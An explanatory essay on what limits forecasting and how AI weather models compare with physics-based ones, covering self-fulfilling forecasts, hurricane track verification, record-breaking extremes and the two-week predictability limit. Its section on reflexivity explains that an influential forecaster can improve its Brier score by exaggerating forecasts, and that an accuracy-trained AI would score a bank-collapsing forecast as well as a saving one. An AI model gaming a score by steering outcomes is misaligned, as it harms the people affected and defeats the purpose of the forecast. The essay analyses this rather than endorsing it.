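The organisers could find it without knowing the formula. If they start at 50% and then always forecast the previous year's attendance, their forecasts go 50%, 60%, 54%, 57.6%, 55.4%, and so on, approaching 56.25%. But this method fails when people react more strongly. If attendance is 1.2 − 1.5f, the forecasts go 50%, 45%, 52.5%, 41.25%, moving further from the correct 48% each year.

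Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved a similar result for machine-learning models that developers keep retraining on new data. If outcomes react weakly enough to the model, and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions, the model eventually stabilizes. Otherwise it may keep changing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that when outcomes react strongly, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute, and proposes using a mixture of models instead.

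Now suppose turnout drops abruptly once the forecast reaches 60%. If the forecast is below 60%, 90% of the town comes, but if it is 60% or more, only 30% comes. Any forecast below 60% is then too low, and any other is too high. No public forecast can be right, however much the forecaster knows about the town, though a forecast kept private could be.

Perdomo showed that choosing forecasts at random can keep them right on average even when people react suddenly. The organisers could forecast 59.9% half the time and 60% the other half. Attendance would then average 60%, almost exactly the average forecast, but each forecast would be wrong by about 30 percentage points.

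Reflexivity also undermines the rule that honest forecasts get the best Brier scores. Suppose cinemas give more screens to films that a forecaster expects to succeed, so that a film's chance of success is 0.6 + 0.2f, where f is the forecast. A forecast of 75% makes the chance 75%, and the expected score is 0.1875. A forecast of 83% raises the chance to only about 77%, but the expected score improves to 0.183. The exaggeration makes the outcome more certain, which improves the score by more than the forecast's error worsens it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues found the same effect in an example with a biased coin.

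In an extreme case, people might trust a forecaster so much that a bank's chance of collapse equals whatever the forecaster says. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would then all be perfectly calibrated. The 50% forecast would have the worst score, 0.25. The 0% forecast would score a perfect zero by reassuring the bank's customers, and the 100% forecast would do the same by causing them to withdraw their money. Training an influential AI only for accuracy would therefore not favor the forecast that saved the bank over the one that caused its collapse.

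Reflexivity is common in financial markets. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research on the Black-Scholes-Merton model, which is used to price options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at an agreed price). That research found that the model "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved. A forecast can also lose its value because traders who act on it move the price.

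### Discoveries nobody has made yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because new knowledge strongly affects history and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. He argued that the same limit applies to machines, since no scientist or computer can predict its own results before reaching them.

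Forecasters often don't need to know a discovery in full to predict it, which weakens the argument. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that two classes of algebra problems, VP and VNP, are different, and AI systems proved it in November 2026. During those 47 years, mathematicians knew what the discovery might be and could have estimated its chances without a proof.

Popper's claim about self-prediction also doesn't rule out one predictor anticipating another. A fast AI might work out what human researchers will find in ten years, though it would then have made the discovery itself. Many outcomes, such as next week's rainfall, hardly depend on new discoveries.

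Even so, experts find discoveries hard to foresee. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from being able to fill in and verify the informal proofs in a research paper. In a 2026 post, Fortnow acknowledged that AI models were finding the proofs themselves, and has given up predicting what they will prove next. If AI speeds up research, forecasts that depend on future technology could become less reliable even while AI gets better at other kinds of forecasting.

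| Limit | More data | More computation | More intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | No help | Can simulate any fixed number of steps | Cannot provide a general method |
| Computational irreducibility | Little help | Helps if the simulation is faster than the real system | Can find predictable large-scale features |
| Worst-case hardness | Little help | Helps with smaller problems | Can find approximations and disprove false conjectures |
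| Rare events | Helps, but may take centuries to collect | Can simulate more cases if the model is sound | Can break events into more common parts |
| Distribution shift | Helps if it covers the new conditions | Little help | Can work out causes and choose what to measure |
| Reflexivity | Shows how people react | Can search for a forecast that comes true | Can model reactions, but a suitable public forecast may not exist |
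| Future discoveries | Shows how fast a field has progressed | Can speed up some research | Can make some discoveries sooner |

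## Why do AI models now beat the best weather forecasts?

Weather forecasting is one of the clearest cases of AI outperforming both human specialists and the conventional models they rely on. For decades, the best forecasts came from programs that solve physics equations for the atmosphere. Newer AI models learn from past weather instead, and the best of them now beat the leading physics-based models on most measures. In 2025 and 2026, one of them also predicted hurricane paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) at most lead times.

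### Forecasting with equations

A physics-based forecast starts with an estimate of what the atmosphere is doing now. Satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft measure only parts of it, so meteorologists combine these measurements with a recent short-range forecast, which fills the gaps. This process, called data assimilation, gives values for temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point on a three-dimensional grid.

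A supercomputer then uses equations for how air, heat and moisture move to calculate the state of the atmosphere a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the end of the forecast. HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has grid points 0.1° apart, or about 11 km at the equator. Many clouds are smaller than that, so the program can't calculate them directly. It uses simplified formulas for their average effect, and errors in these formulas can spoil a forecast even when the measurements are good.

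ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts.

### Learning from past weather

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather) that ECMWF produced by combining decades of observations with a single modern physics model. This makes it complete and consistent, unlike the raw observations. At four states a day, the data from 1979 to 2017 provide about 57,000 states of the global atmosphere, each covering about a million points on the Earth's surface.

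During training, a neural network receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state six hours later. The training program compares the prediction with the reanalysis, adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as the next starting point, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Errors can build up from step to step, so Pangu-Weather, an early model, has a separate network for 24-hour steps, which reduces the 40 steps to ten.

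James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that AI weather models find patterns in historical records too subtle for a person to extract. The models aren't given the equations of atmospheric physics, but they still depend on physics indirectly. A physics model helped produce the reanalysis data they learn from, and most of them start their forecasts from a conventional weather centre's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A few newer models forecast directly from observations.

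### Many forecasts instead of an average

Developers trained the first AI models to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. A storm might be equally likely to hit a town, with winds of 40 metres per second, or miss it, with winds of 10. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is then 25, which is wrong in both cases. Over a ten-day forecast, this averaging smooths out storms and heatwaves.

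Newer models produce ensembles. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. It starts with random noise and gradually removes it until a plausible next state of the atmosphere is left. Different noise gives a different state, and running each state forward gives a different forecast for the ensemble.

DeepMind's later WeatherNext models use a method called FGN. As Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, explain, it combines four separately trained networks, and small random changes to each network produce further ensemble members. Developers train the networks with a score for whole ensembles, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

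$$\text{CRPS} = \text{average distance from a member to the outcome} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average distance between two members})$$

Lower scores are better. In the storm example, any single forecast between 10 and 40 has an expected score of 15. An ensemble with half its members at 10 and half at 40 is also 15 away from the outcome on average, but two members picked at random are 15 apart on average, and subtracting half of that gives a score of 7.5. The network therefore scores better by producing both possibilities than by averaging them.

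These models are also fast. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), a 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of the company's AI chips. This speed let DeepMind expand its cyclone ensemble from 50 members to 1,000 in 2026. If a storm has a 1% chance of strengthening suddenly, about 60% of 50-member ensembles would not show it happening at all, while a 1,000-member ensemble would show it in about ten members.

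*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared these ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% lower than the physics ensemble's, and GenCast's was 17% lower. Weather services usually correct their raw forecasts statistically before issuing them, and a standard correction improved the physics ensemble by 14%. WeatherNext 2 was still about 13% better than the corrected ensemble, but GenCast was only slightly better.

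### Hurricane tracks in 2025 and 2026

Every six hours, the NHC forecasts where the centre of each Atlantic and eastern Pacific storm will be over the next five days. After the season, its staff compare these forecasts with the storms' actual paths. The table shows the average errors for 2025 from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), converted to kilometres. The baseline is a simple statistical forecast that uses past storms and the storm's current motion.

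| Hours ahead | Atlantic: baseline | Atlantic: ECMWF physics | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: NHC | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 164 | 70 | 58 | 49 | 51 | 51 |
| 48 | 354 | 121 | 91 | 77 | 76 | 72 |
| 72 | 544 | 190 | 151 | 123 | 97 | 84 |
| 96 | 699 | 234 | 211 | 207 | 144 | 105 |
| 120 | 794 | 323 | 312 | 321 | 207 | 162 |

Three days ahead in the Atlantic, DeepMind's average error was 18% smaller than the NHC's. Five days ahead, the NHC was slightly better than DeepMind, and HCCA, a weighted combination of several models, beat both with an average error of 301 km. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's advantage was largest four days ahead, at 27%.

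The comparison includes only models whose forecasts were ready before the NHC issued its own, so the human forecasters could often see DeepMind's forecast alongside the others. At most lead times, they still did slightly worse than if they had copied it. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average across the published experiments they pooled.

The samples are small, though. The five-day Atlantic figures come from 59 forecasts, many of them for the same storms, and exclude the season's first two storms because DeepMind's model was not yet available.

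DeepMind's model kept its lead in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures that Franklin compiled up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model's track errors were smaller than the NHC's, by as much as 30% at five days, and it was still ahead in mid-October. These figures are preliminary, and the NHC published its full results for 2025 only at the end of March 2026. The 2026 figures probably depend mainly on Pacific storms, since *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (WeatherNation, 2026) counts 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific and ten in the Atlantic, only one of which became a hurricane.

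That hurricane was Isaias, which hit Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Early on, the physics-based models favoured a weak, slow storm that would come ashore farther west, towards Mississippi or Louisiana. The AI models predicted a stronger, faster one heading for Alabama or the Florida panhandle. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by the company HurriLab, which found that DeepMind's forecasts were the most accurate on location and, three days ahead, predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The European and American physics ensembles predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late, and their track errors were more than double the five-year average. The AI ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service did better than the physics ensembles but worse than DeepMind's model.

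Chalumeau and colleagues found a similar order across 41 storms in 2025 when they measured how much probability each ensemble gave to a storm's actual position. FGN beat ECMWF's physics ensemble about 90% of the time, GenCast beat it 78% of the time, and FGN beat GenCast 61% of the time. However, the researchers note that in TCBench, another 2026 benchmark, an American physics ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles tested.

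### Storm strength and the work of forecasters

AI has a smaller advantage, if any, in predicting how strong a storm will get. In 2025, three-day forecasts of wind speed in the Atlantic from DeepMind and the NHC were both off by an average of 27 km/h. In the eastern Pacific, the NHC's forecasts were off by 19 km/h and DeepMind's by 24 km/h. Lowry reports that DeepMind roughly matched the NHC on strength in 2026, while HCCA did best.

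Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast placed strong winds in cyclones more accurately than the physics ensemble but made the peak winds too weak. One likely reason is that ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. The models' winds resembled those in ERA5 even after further training on ECMWF's operational data. The models did reproduce the relationship between stronger winds and lower pressure almost as it appears in the operational data, so they had learned much of a cyclone's structure.

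ECMWF's AI model had the same problem more severely. In 2025 it predicted tracks well, but its forecasts of strength were worse than a simple climatological estimate. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. So far the correction applies only to the single forecast, and the ensemble still predicts hurricanes that are too weak.

DeepMind reduced the problem by also training its cyclone model on observations of nearly 5,000 past storms. The company found that, for storms in 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind structure were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Meteorologists had thought predicting strength required a very fine grid, because strength depends on small-scale processes near the storm's core. DeepMind's model works with data on a 28 km grid, and the company says it does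 not yet fully understand why a grid this coarse is enough.

Human forecasters still do some things better. Between 2023 and 2025, the NHC correctly predicted more cases of rapid intensification (a rise in wind speed of at least 56 km/h in a day) than the models it was compared with, though DeepMind's model ran in only the last of those seasons. AI can also help forecasters, as it did in 2025, when DeepMind's forecast that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica helped the NHC warn people early.

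Human forecasters also keep their predictions steady. A model may move a storm's predicted path back and forth every six hours, while the NHC changes its forecast gradually until it is confident that a shift is real. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had much smaller errors than the NHC's, but the early ones jumped around far more. Lowry explains that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials can't easily start and cancel an evacuation several times. Part of DeepMind's lead may therefore come from this choice.

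### Weather outside the training data

A model that learns from past weather might fail when something unprecedented happens. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out of distribution gray swan tropical cyclones* (2025) by removing strong storms from the training data of an early model, FourCastNet. A "gray swan" is a physically possible but extremely rare event. Sun and colleagues trained five versions of the model on weather from 1979 to 2015 and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023.

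All the versions predicted ordinary global weather about equally well, but the one trained without cyclones of Category 3 or above could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast Category 5 storms accurately. Versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin did better and showed some skill in that basin, apparently because they had learned from strong storms in other parts of the world.

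*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks more accurately than physics-based models overall, but less accurately when a storm turned suddenly, as Typhoon Khanun did in 2023.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every grid point and calendar month, they found the hottest, coldest and windiest conditions in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, then looked for cases that broke these records. Counting each grid point and time separately, 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Most of the AI models they tested beat HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking conditions at almost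 every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

Critics replied that the AI models in this study were trained to predict averages, while HRES gives one possible course of events. Suppose a town's record for July is 40 °C, and the best possible forecast is a 20% chance of 42 °C and an 80% chance of 37 °C. The average is 38 °C, so a model that predicts the average perfectly will still be 4 °C too low if the record is broken. The hotter the record-breaking day, the larger this error will be. An ensemble would show the 20% chance of 42 °C.

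Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They also compared the models on cases where the forecast itself exceeded a record, and HRES still did better, which is harder to explain by averaging. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same recalibration to the single forecasts of HRES and the same three AI models. GraphCast and FuXi, two of the AI models, then gave the most information about extremes in most settings, including for record-breaking events. Before recalibration, their forecasts were too mild but still helped identify when an extreme was likely.

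Newer AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble without such a correction. Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record-breaking heat three days ahead was 24% lower than the physics ensemble's. When a heat record was broken, the temperature was higher than every forecast in the physics ensemble in 39–45% of cases, depending on the lead time, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, all the physics forecasts made three and a half days earlier were too cool. A statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's misses to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

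*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on weather from 2022 that broke records set since 1979. The AI models beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold at nearly all lead times from two to ten days, and their advantage on heat grew with the margin by which the record was broken. For wind, the advantage shrank at larger margins and longer lead times. Checking the forecasts against a different reconstruction of the weather could reverse the ranking of single-forecast models, so small differences between models are hard to interpret.

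These replies largely resolve the worry about heat and cold records, but they don't overturn the cyclone experiment. A temperature that is new for London is ordinary in many other places, so an AI model's training data may include similar conditions from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because it resembled past extremes in other regions. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones everywhere from the training data, so their model had nothing similar to learn from. A newer model might still fail in the same way on a storm stronger than any on record. Zhang and Engelke suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data or combining AI with physics-based models, and Physics World reports that they are now testing AI ensembles.

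### What made weather a good task for AI

Few other fields have as much data as weather forecasting. The whole atmosphere obeys the same physical laws, so a model can learn about rare storms partly from ordinary weather, and about one region from another. DeepMind's model would probably have done much worse if it had learned only from its 5,000 past cyclones.

Those laws also stay the same, so a relationship between pressure and wind that held in 1985 still holds in 2026. Publishing a forecast does not change the weather either. The warming climate causes some distribution shift, but the results on record heat suggest that the best models have handled it so far.

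Developers also find out quickly when a model is wrong. They can check a ten-day forecast ten days later, and they can test a new model on years of past forecasts in WeatherBench 2, a public archive. The National Hurricane Center's annual verification compares the models with experts on the same storms.

Finally, the physics-based models had errors that data could correct. The simple statistical correction that Wessel and colleagues tested gained 14% without new measurements or a better understanding of the atmosphere, and a neural network can find much more complicated errors. Under the horizon formula for imperfect models, such gains continue only until errors in the starting state become the main problem.

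## Has AI moved the two-week limit on weather forecasts?

Since the 1960s, meteorologists have generally thought that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. AI models have made forecasts within that range more accurate, but none has yet produced a usable forecast of daily weather beyond it. One experiment with an AI model suggests the limit may be a month or more. Other researchers think the experiment reveals more about AI models than about the atmosphere.

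### Where the two weeks come from

As Lorenz (1982) explained, most estimates of the limit come from running a weather model from two or more similar starting states and measuring how quickly the runs separate. In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues reported that such errors doubled every five days in an early global model. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to that result. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in 14 days. But by the same reasoning, each halving of the initial error would add five days to the forecast.

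In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz argued that these gains would run out. Small weather features change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster and then spread to larger features. He estimated that forecasters could predict individual clouds about an hour ahead, storm systems a few days ahead and the largest weather patterns a few weeks ahead.

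The exact limit depends on how the wind's energy divides between large and small features. Let k be the number of waves that fit into a fixed distance, so that a large k means small features, and let E(k) be the energy at each k. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, explain that only one combination of the two has the units of a time:

$$T \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{k^3E(k)}}$$

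T is roughly how long an error takes to spoil the forecast of features of that size. Lorenz assumed that energy falls as $k^{-5/3}$, as it does in ordinary turbulence. T is then proportional to $k^{-2/3}$, and halving the size of the features multiplies it by $2^{-2/3}$, or 0.63. If forecasters measure smaller and smaller features, the total time they gain is

$$T\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{T}{1-0.63} \approx 2.7\,T$$

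where T is now the time for the largest features.

Suppose an error takes five days to spoil the forecast of weather systems 5,000 km across. Forecasters who measure only those systems can forecast five days ahead. Also measuring features half as large extends that to 8.1 days, and halving the size again extends it to 10.1. Measuring everything down to about 10 km gives 13.4 days, and perfect measurements of everything smaller would add only about three hours. In Lorenz's 1963 equations, by contrast, the gains from better measurements never shrink.

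In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Palmer (2024) calls the 1969 result the "real butterfly effect" because it was the subject of *Predictability*, the talk that made the butterfly famous. In that talk, Lorenz (1972) asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, and added that if one flap could do so, so could every other flap. In *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) object that friction between air molecules would damp out a real butterfly's flap. That seems right, but the argument doesn't depend on butterflies, since errors in measuring clouds are enough.

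If small features had less energy, so that $E(k)$ fell as $k^{-3}$, then $k^3E(k)$ would be the same at every size, each halving would add another five days, and the sum would have no limit. *The (real) butterfly effect* (Leung, 2020) reports that energy in the real atmosphere falls roughly as $k^{-3}$ for large weather systems and as $k^{-5/3}$ for features smaller than a few hundred kilometres. Better measurements of large systems should therefore bring fairly steady gains, while measuring features below that size should bring diminishing returns.

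This is a strong argument but not a proof. When Palmer wrote, nobody had shown that the full equations of fluid motion behave this way. Mathematicians have proved the opposite for a simplified, two-dimensional fluid, where a small enough initial error allows a forecast of any length. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two results by explaining that the theorem helps only forecasters who can follow motions so small that friction smooths them out, which is impossible in practice. Vonich and Hakim add that Lorenz's 1969 model left out some processes that drive real storm systems, as Lorenz later acknowledged.

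More realistic models have raised the estimate only modestly. Vonich and Hakim cite a limit of about 15 days in the mid-latitudes if forecasters cut today's initial errors tenfold. Pairs of almost identical high-resolution simulations gave 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics. Ensembles, which average out random errors, could keep some skill for about 23 days. Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth put the limit at 129 days, which is how long sunlight takes to replace all the energy in the atmosphere. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes this as an upper limit, and whether forecasters could get anywhere near it depends on future technology.

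### A month-long forecast made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim wanted to know how long a forecast could stay accurate if it began from the best possible starting state. They used a version of the AI model GraphCast with grid points 1° apart, or about 110 km at the equator. They worked out the starting state from the weather that followed it.

For each start time, Vonich and Hakim ran a two-day forecast from the ERA5 reanalysis and compared it with what had happened. Because the model was a neural network, they could calculate how a small change to any input would affect the final error. They used this to slightly adjust the temperatures, winds and other values in the starting state to reduce the error, then ran the forecast again. After 100 rounds, they lengthened the forecast by three days and repeated the process until it reached 14 days.

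They did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020. Ten days ahead, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in forecasts from the original starting states, and at least 77% lower in every case. For 61 of the start times, they used more precise arithmetic and continued the adjustment to 32 days. Meteorologists often count a forecast as useful as long as its predicted departures from normal weather correlate with the actual ones at 0.6 or higher. By this standard, these forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns were useful for 27.5 days, and they still had detectable skill at 33 days.

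Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the researchers needed to know the weather for the rest of March to find a starting state for 1 March. When they instead added the same average adjustment to every starting state, regardless of date, the error fell by only 1–2%.

The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for about a month from some starting states, but those states need not be closer to the truth than the originals. Similarly, someone who knew how a real pinball had bounced twelve times could probably find a launch angle that reproduces those bounces in a slightly faulty simulation, because tiny changes in the angle greatly alter the later bounces. If the simulation had a disk in the wrong place, the best angle would compensate for that error and would differ from the real launch angle.

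To check for this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. The adjustments reduced its error four days ahead by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and made some of its forecasts worse. They therefore seem to correct some real errors in the reanalysis but also compensate for GraphCast's own faults. The test may understate the real corrections, because Pangu-Weather uses only one of GraphCast's two successive input states and omits some of the variables. The average adjustment also makes physical sense. It strengthens the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5.

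The adjustments might also exploit quirks of the network, much as tiny changes to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it. Vonich and Hakim think this is unlikely, because the forecast from each adjusted starting state had to match 56 later states in a row, and ten times as many rounds of adjustment barely improved the match.

They also conclude that small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather. GraphCast's grid is too coarse to represent a thunderstorm. If thunderstorms made the large-scale weather unpredictable within two weeks, no starting state on such a grid should produce a forecast that follows the real weather for a month. Hindsight weakens this argument too, because an adjusted starting state could contain hidden information about what the thunderstorms later did. Small errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so a change of one part in a million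 could grow to full size in 20 days. A stronger test, which Vonich and Hakim suggest as future work, would be to run the adjusted states in a physics-based model.

### AI models without the butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for finding the limit. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig made five copies of one starting state that differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement uncertainty. They ran these in six AI models and in ICON, a German physics-based model. In the most detailed version of ICON, the energy of the differences between the copies grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining.

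None of the AI models reproduced this. In Pangu-Weather and the much larger Aurora, the tiny differences grew as slowly as large errors do. GraphCast showed fast early growth, but this came from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, not rain. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM also showed fast growth, but it disappeared when the researchers switched to a different type of processor.

Selz and Craig then varied the initial uncertainty between today's level and a thousandth of it. As it shrank, ICON's forecasts lasted longer at first, then levelled off at 12–13 days. Forecasts from Pangu-Weather and Aurora kept lengthening at the same rate, which would imply that good enough measurements could extend a forecast indefinitely. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models that produce ensembles. Errors in these models did spread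 from small features to large ones, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth poorly.

ICON is also only a model, so its limit of 12–13 days does not refute Vonich and Hakim. But there is good reason to trust it more than the AI models on this question. They were trained on estimates of past weather whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the differences in Selz and Craig's main test, so they could not learn how such tiny differences grow. The lack of a butterfly effect in these models is therefore weak evidence that the atmosphere lacks one.

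The missing effect doesn't seem to harm everyday forecasts. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the effect becomes the main problem only when initial errors fall to about a tenth of today's. Until then, errors in large features matter more, as Durran and Gingrich (2014) also suggested after studying two winter storms. Pangu-Weather's forecasts are useful for about nine days, while most estimates put the limit at around 15. Forecasters could therefore gain several days from better models and measurements before reaching Lorenz's limit.

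### How leaving out detail can help

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models forecast well partly because they lack the butterfly effect. They attribute both the models' skill and the missing butterfly effect to coarse-graining, meaning that the training data leave out small features and fast changes.

They tested this on Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separately trained networks that step forward by 24, six, three or one hour. Longer steps leave out more of the fast changes. The designers intended forecasts to switch between the networks, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one on its own. Forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps. Tiny initial differences also grew much faster with one-hour steps, beginning in the smallest features and spreading to larger ones,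 somewhat as they do in ICON.

A simpler possible explanation for the loss of accuracy is that the one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps to cover each day, and every step can add an error. The network also produced small-scale variations that barely exist in its training data. We therefore can't conclude from the Pangu-Weather result alone that coarse-graining is responsible.

A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a toy atmosphere with eight slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which represent small features. They trained networks of the same design on different parts of its data. When trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, the networks forecast them accurately and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest time step showed something very like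 the butterfly effect, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Networks trained without the fast variables mostly lacked the effect even at the shortest time step, so taking more steps can't be the cause.

Thunderstorms show how leaving out detail might help. A physics-based model that simulates individual storms soon puts many of them in the wrong places, and the misplaced storms cause errors in the larger winds. An AI model trained on coarse data learns only how a region's storms usually affect those winds, so it has no individual storms to misplace. The cloud formulas in conventional models also avoid this problem, but people have to design them.

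Real storms still disturb the winds, even when a coarse-grained model leaves them out. Their effect sometimes differs from the average, and these differences build up until the forecast fails. Leaving out detail can therefore bring a forecast closer to the limit, but it is no reason to expect a usable forecast beyond it.

The same explanation accounts for AI's surprising ability to "forecast" the past. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one network to work backwards from each day's weather to the previous day's. Its predictions were useful for 6.5 days into the past, while those of a matching forward network were useful for 9.1 days into the future. Running the physics equations backwards fails almost immediately, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences, and reversing them magnifies every small error. A network that leaves out the smallest features avoids much of this error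 growth.

Coarse-graining may also help explain why AI models need so little data. By one earlier estimate, forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, because the records would have to include a close match to the current weather. AI models need only about 40 years, partly because they don't need a match in every detail.

### Beyond two weeks

The two-week limit applies to the weather on particular days. Judt (2018) notes in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* that simulations of this limit do not test how predictable monthly averages or seasonal patterns are.

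Averages are easier to predict because much of the day-to-day variation cancels out. Suppose El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, makes a region's winter 1 °C warmer, while its daily temperatures typically vary by 5 °C. That 1 °C makes little difference to the forecast for any one day. But if each spell of weather lasts about five days, a 90-day winter has 18 roughly independent spells, and its average temperature varies by only 5/√18, or about 1.2 °C, so a 1 °C shift is large enough to be worth forecasting. The ocean also changes slowly, which gives forecasters time to anticipate the shift.

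ECMWF was making such forecasts well before the current AI models. By 2013 its monthly ensemble could predict the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a large area of tropical rain that moves eastward around the globe, up to about 27 days ahead. Its seasonal system could predict months ahead how El Niño would affect average sea temperatures and how much overall tropical storm activity an ocean basin would have.

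An AI model can do this only if it keeps producing realistic weather long after its forecasts stop matching the actual weather. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in runs of two simulated years. For air temperature near the ground, the table shows when each model "blew up", meaning that its highest or lowest values began to grow exponentially, and when it stopped following the seasons.

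| Model | Days until it blew up | Days until it lost the seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | More than 730 | More than 730 |
| SFNO | More than 730 | More than 730 |
| DLESyM | More than 730 | More than 730 |
| Pangu-Weather | More than 730 | 126 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 |
| AIFS (ECMWF's AI model) | 268 | 516 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 |

A model can remain stable and still fail to reproduce the seasons. Pangu-Weather settled into an unchanging state, probably because it has no information about the date. Aurora and AIFS take the date as an input and rely on it heavily. When they were given January weather with a June date, both switched to June-like weather within days. Aurora also recovered realistic weather after starting from a picture of a cat. So a stable model may reproduce typical June weather without being able to predict how next June will differ.

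AI models built for climate simulation usually have coarser grids, and some remain stable for much longer. Lehmann and colleagues report that ACE2 has run for up to 1,000 simulated years, while NeuralGCM stayed stable for 40 years from 22 of 37 starting states. But a stable model can still respond wrongly to rising greenhouse gases. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that coarse-graining helps with ten-day forecasts but may remove physics that matters for the climate. In simplified tests, models trained without some of a system's variables failed to reproduce how the system responds to outside changes.

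## Which physical and biological systems can AI simulate better than experts?

Many questions in physics, chemistry and biology are about stable or average properties, such as the shape a protein settles into, the energy of a crystal, or the average rate at which heat leaks out of a plasma. Chaos barely limits these predictions, unlike a forecast of Saturday's weather, which has to get one exact course of events right. The usual obstacles are the amount of computation required and gaps in the data, and AI can help with both. It has greatly improved predictions of the shapes of single proteins and the forces between atoms. In fluid simulation, many of the published gains shrank or disappeared when researchers checked them.

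### Why stable shapes and averages are predictable

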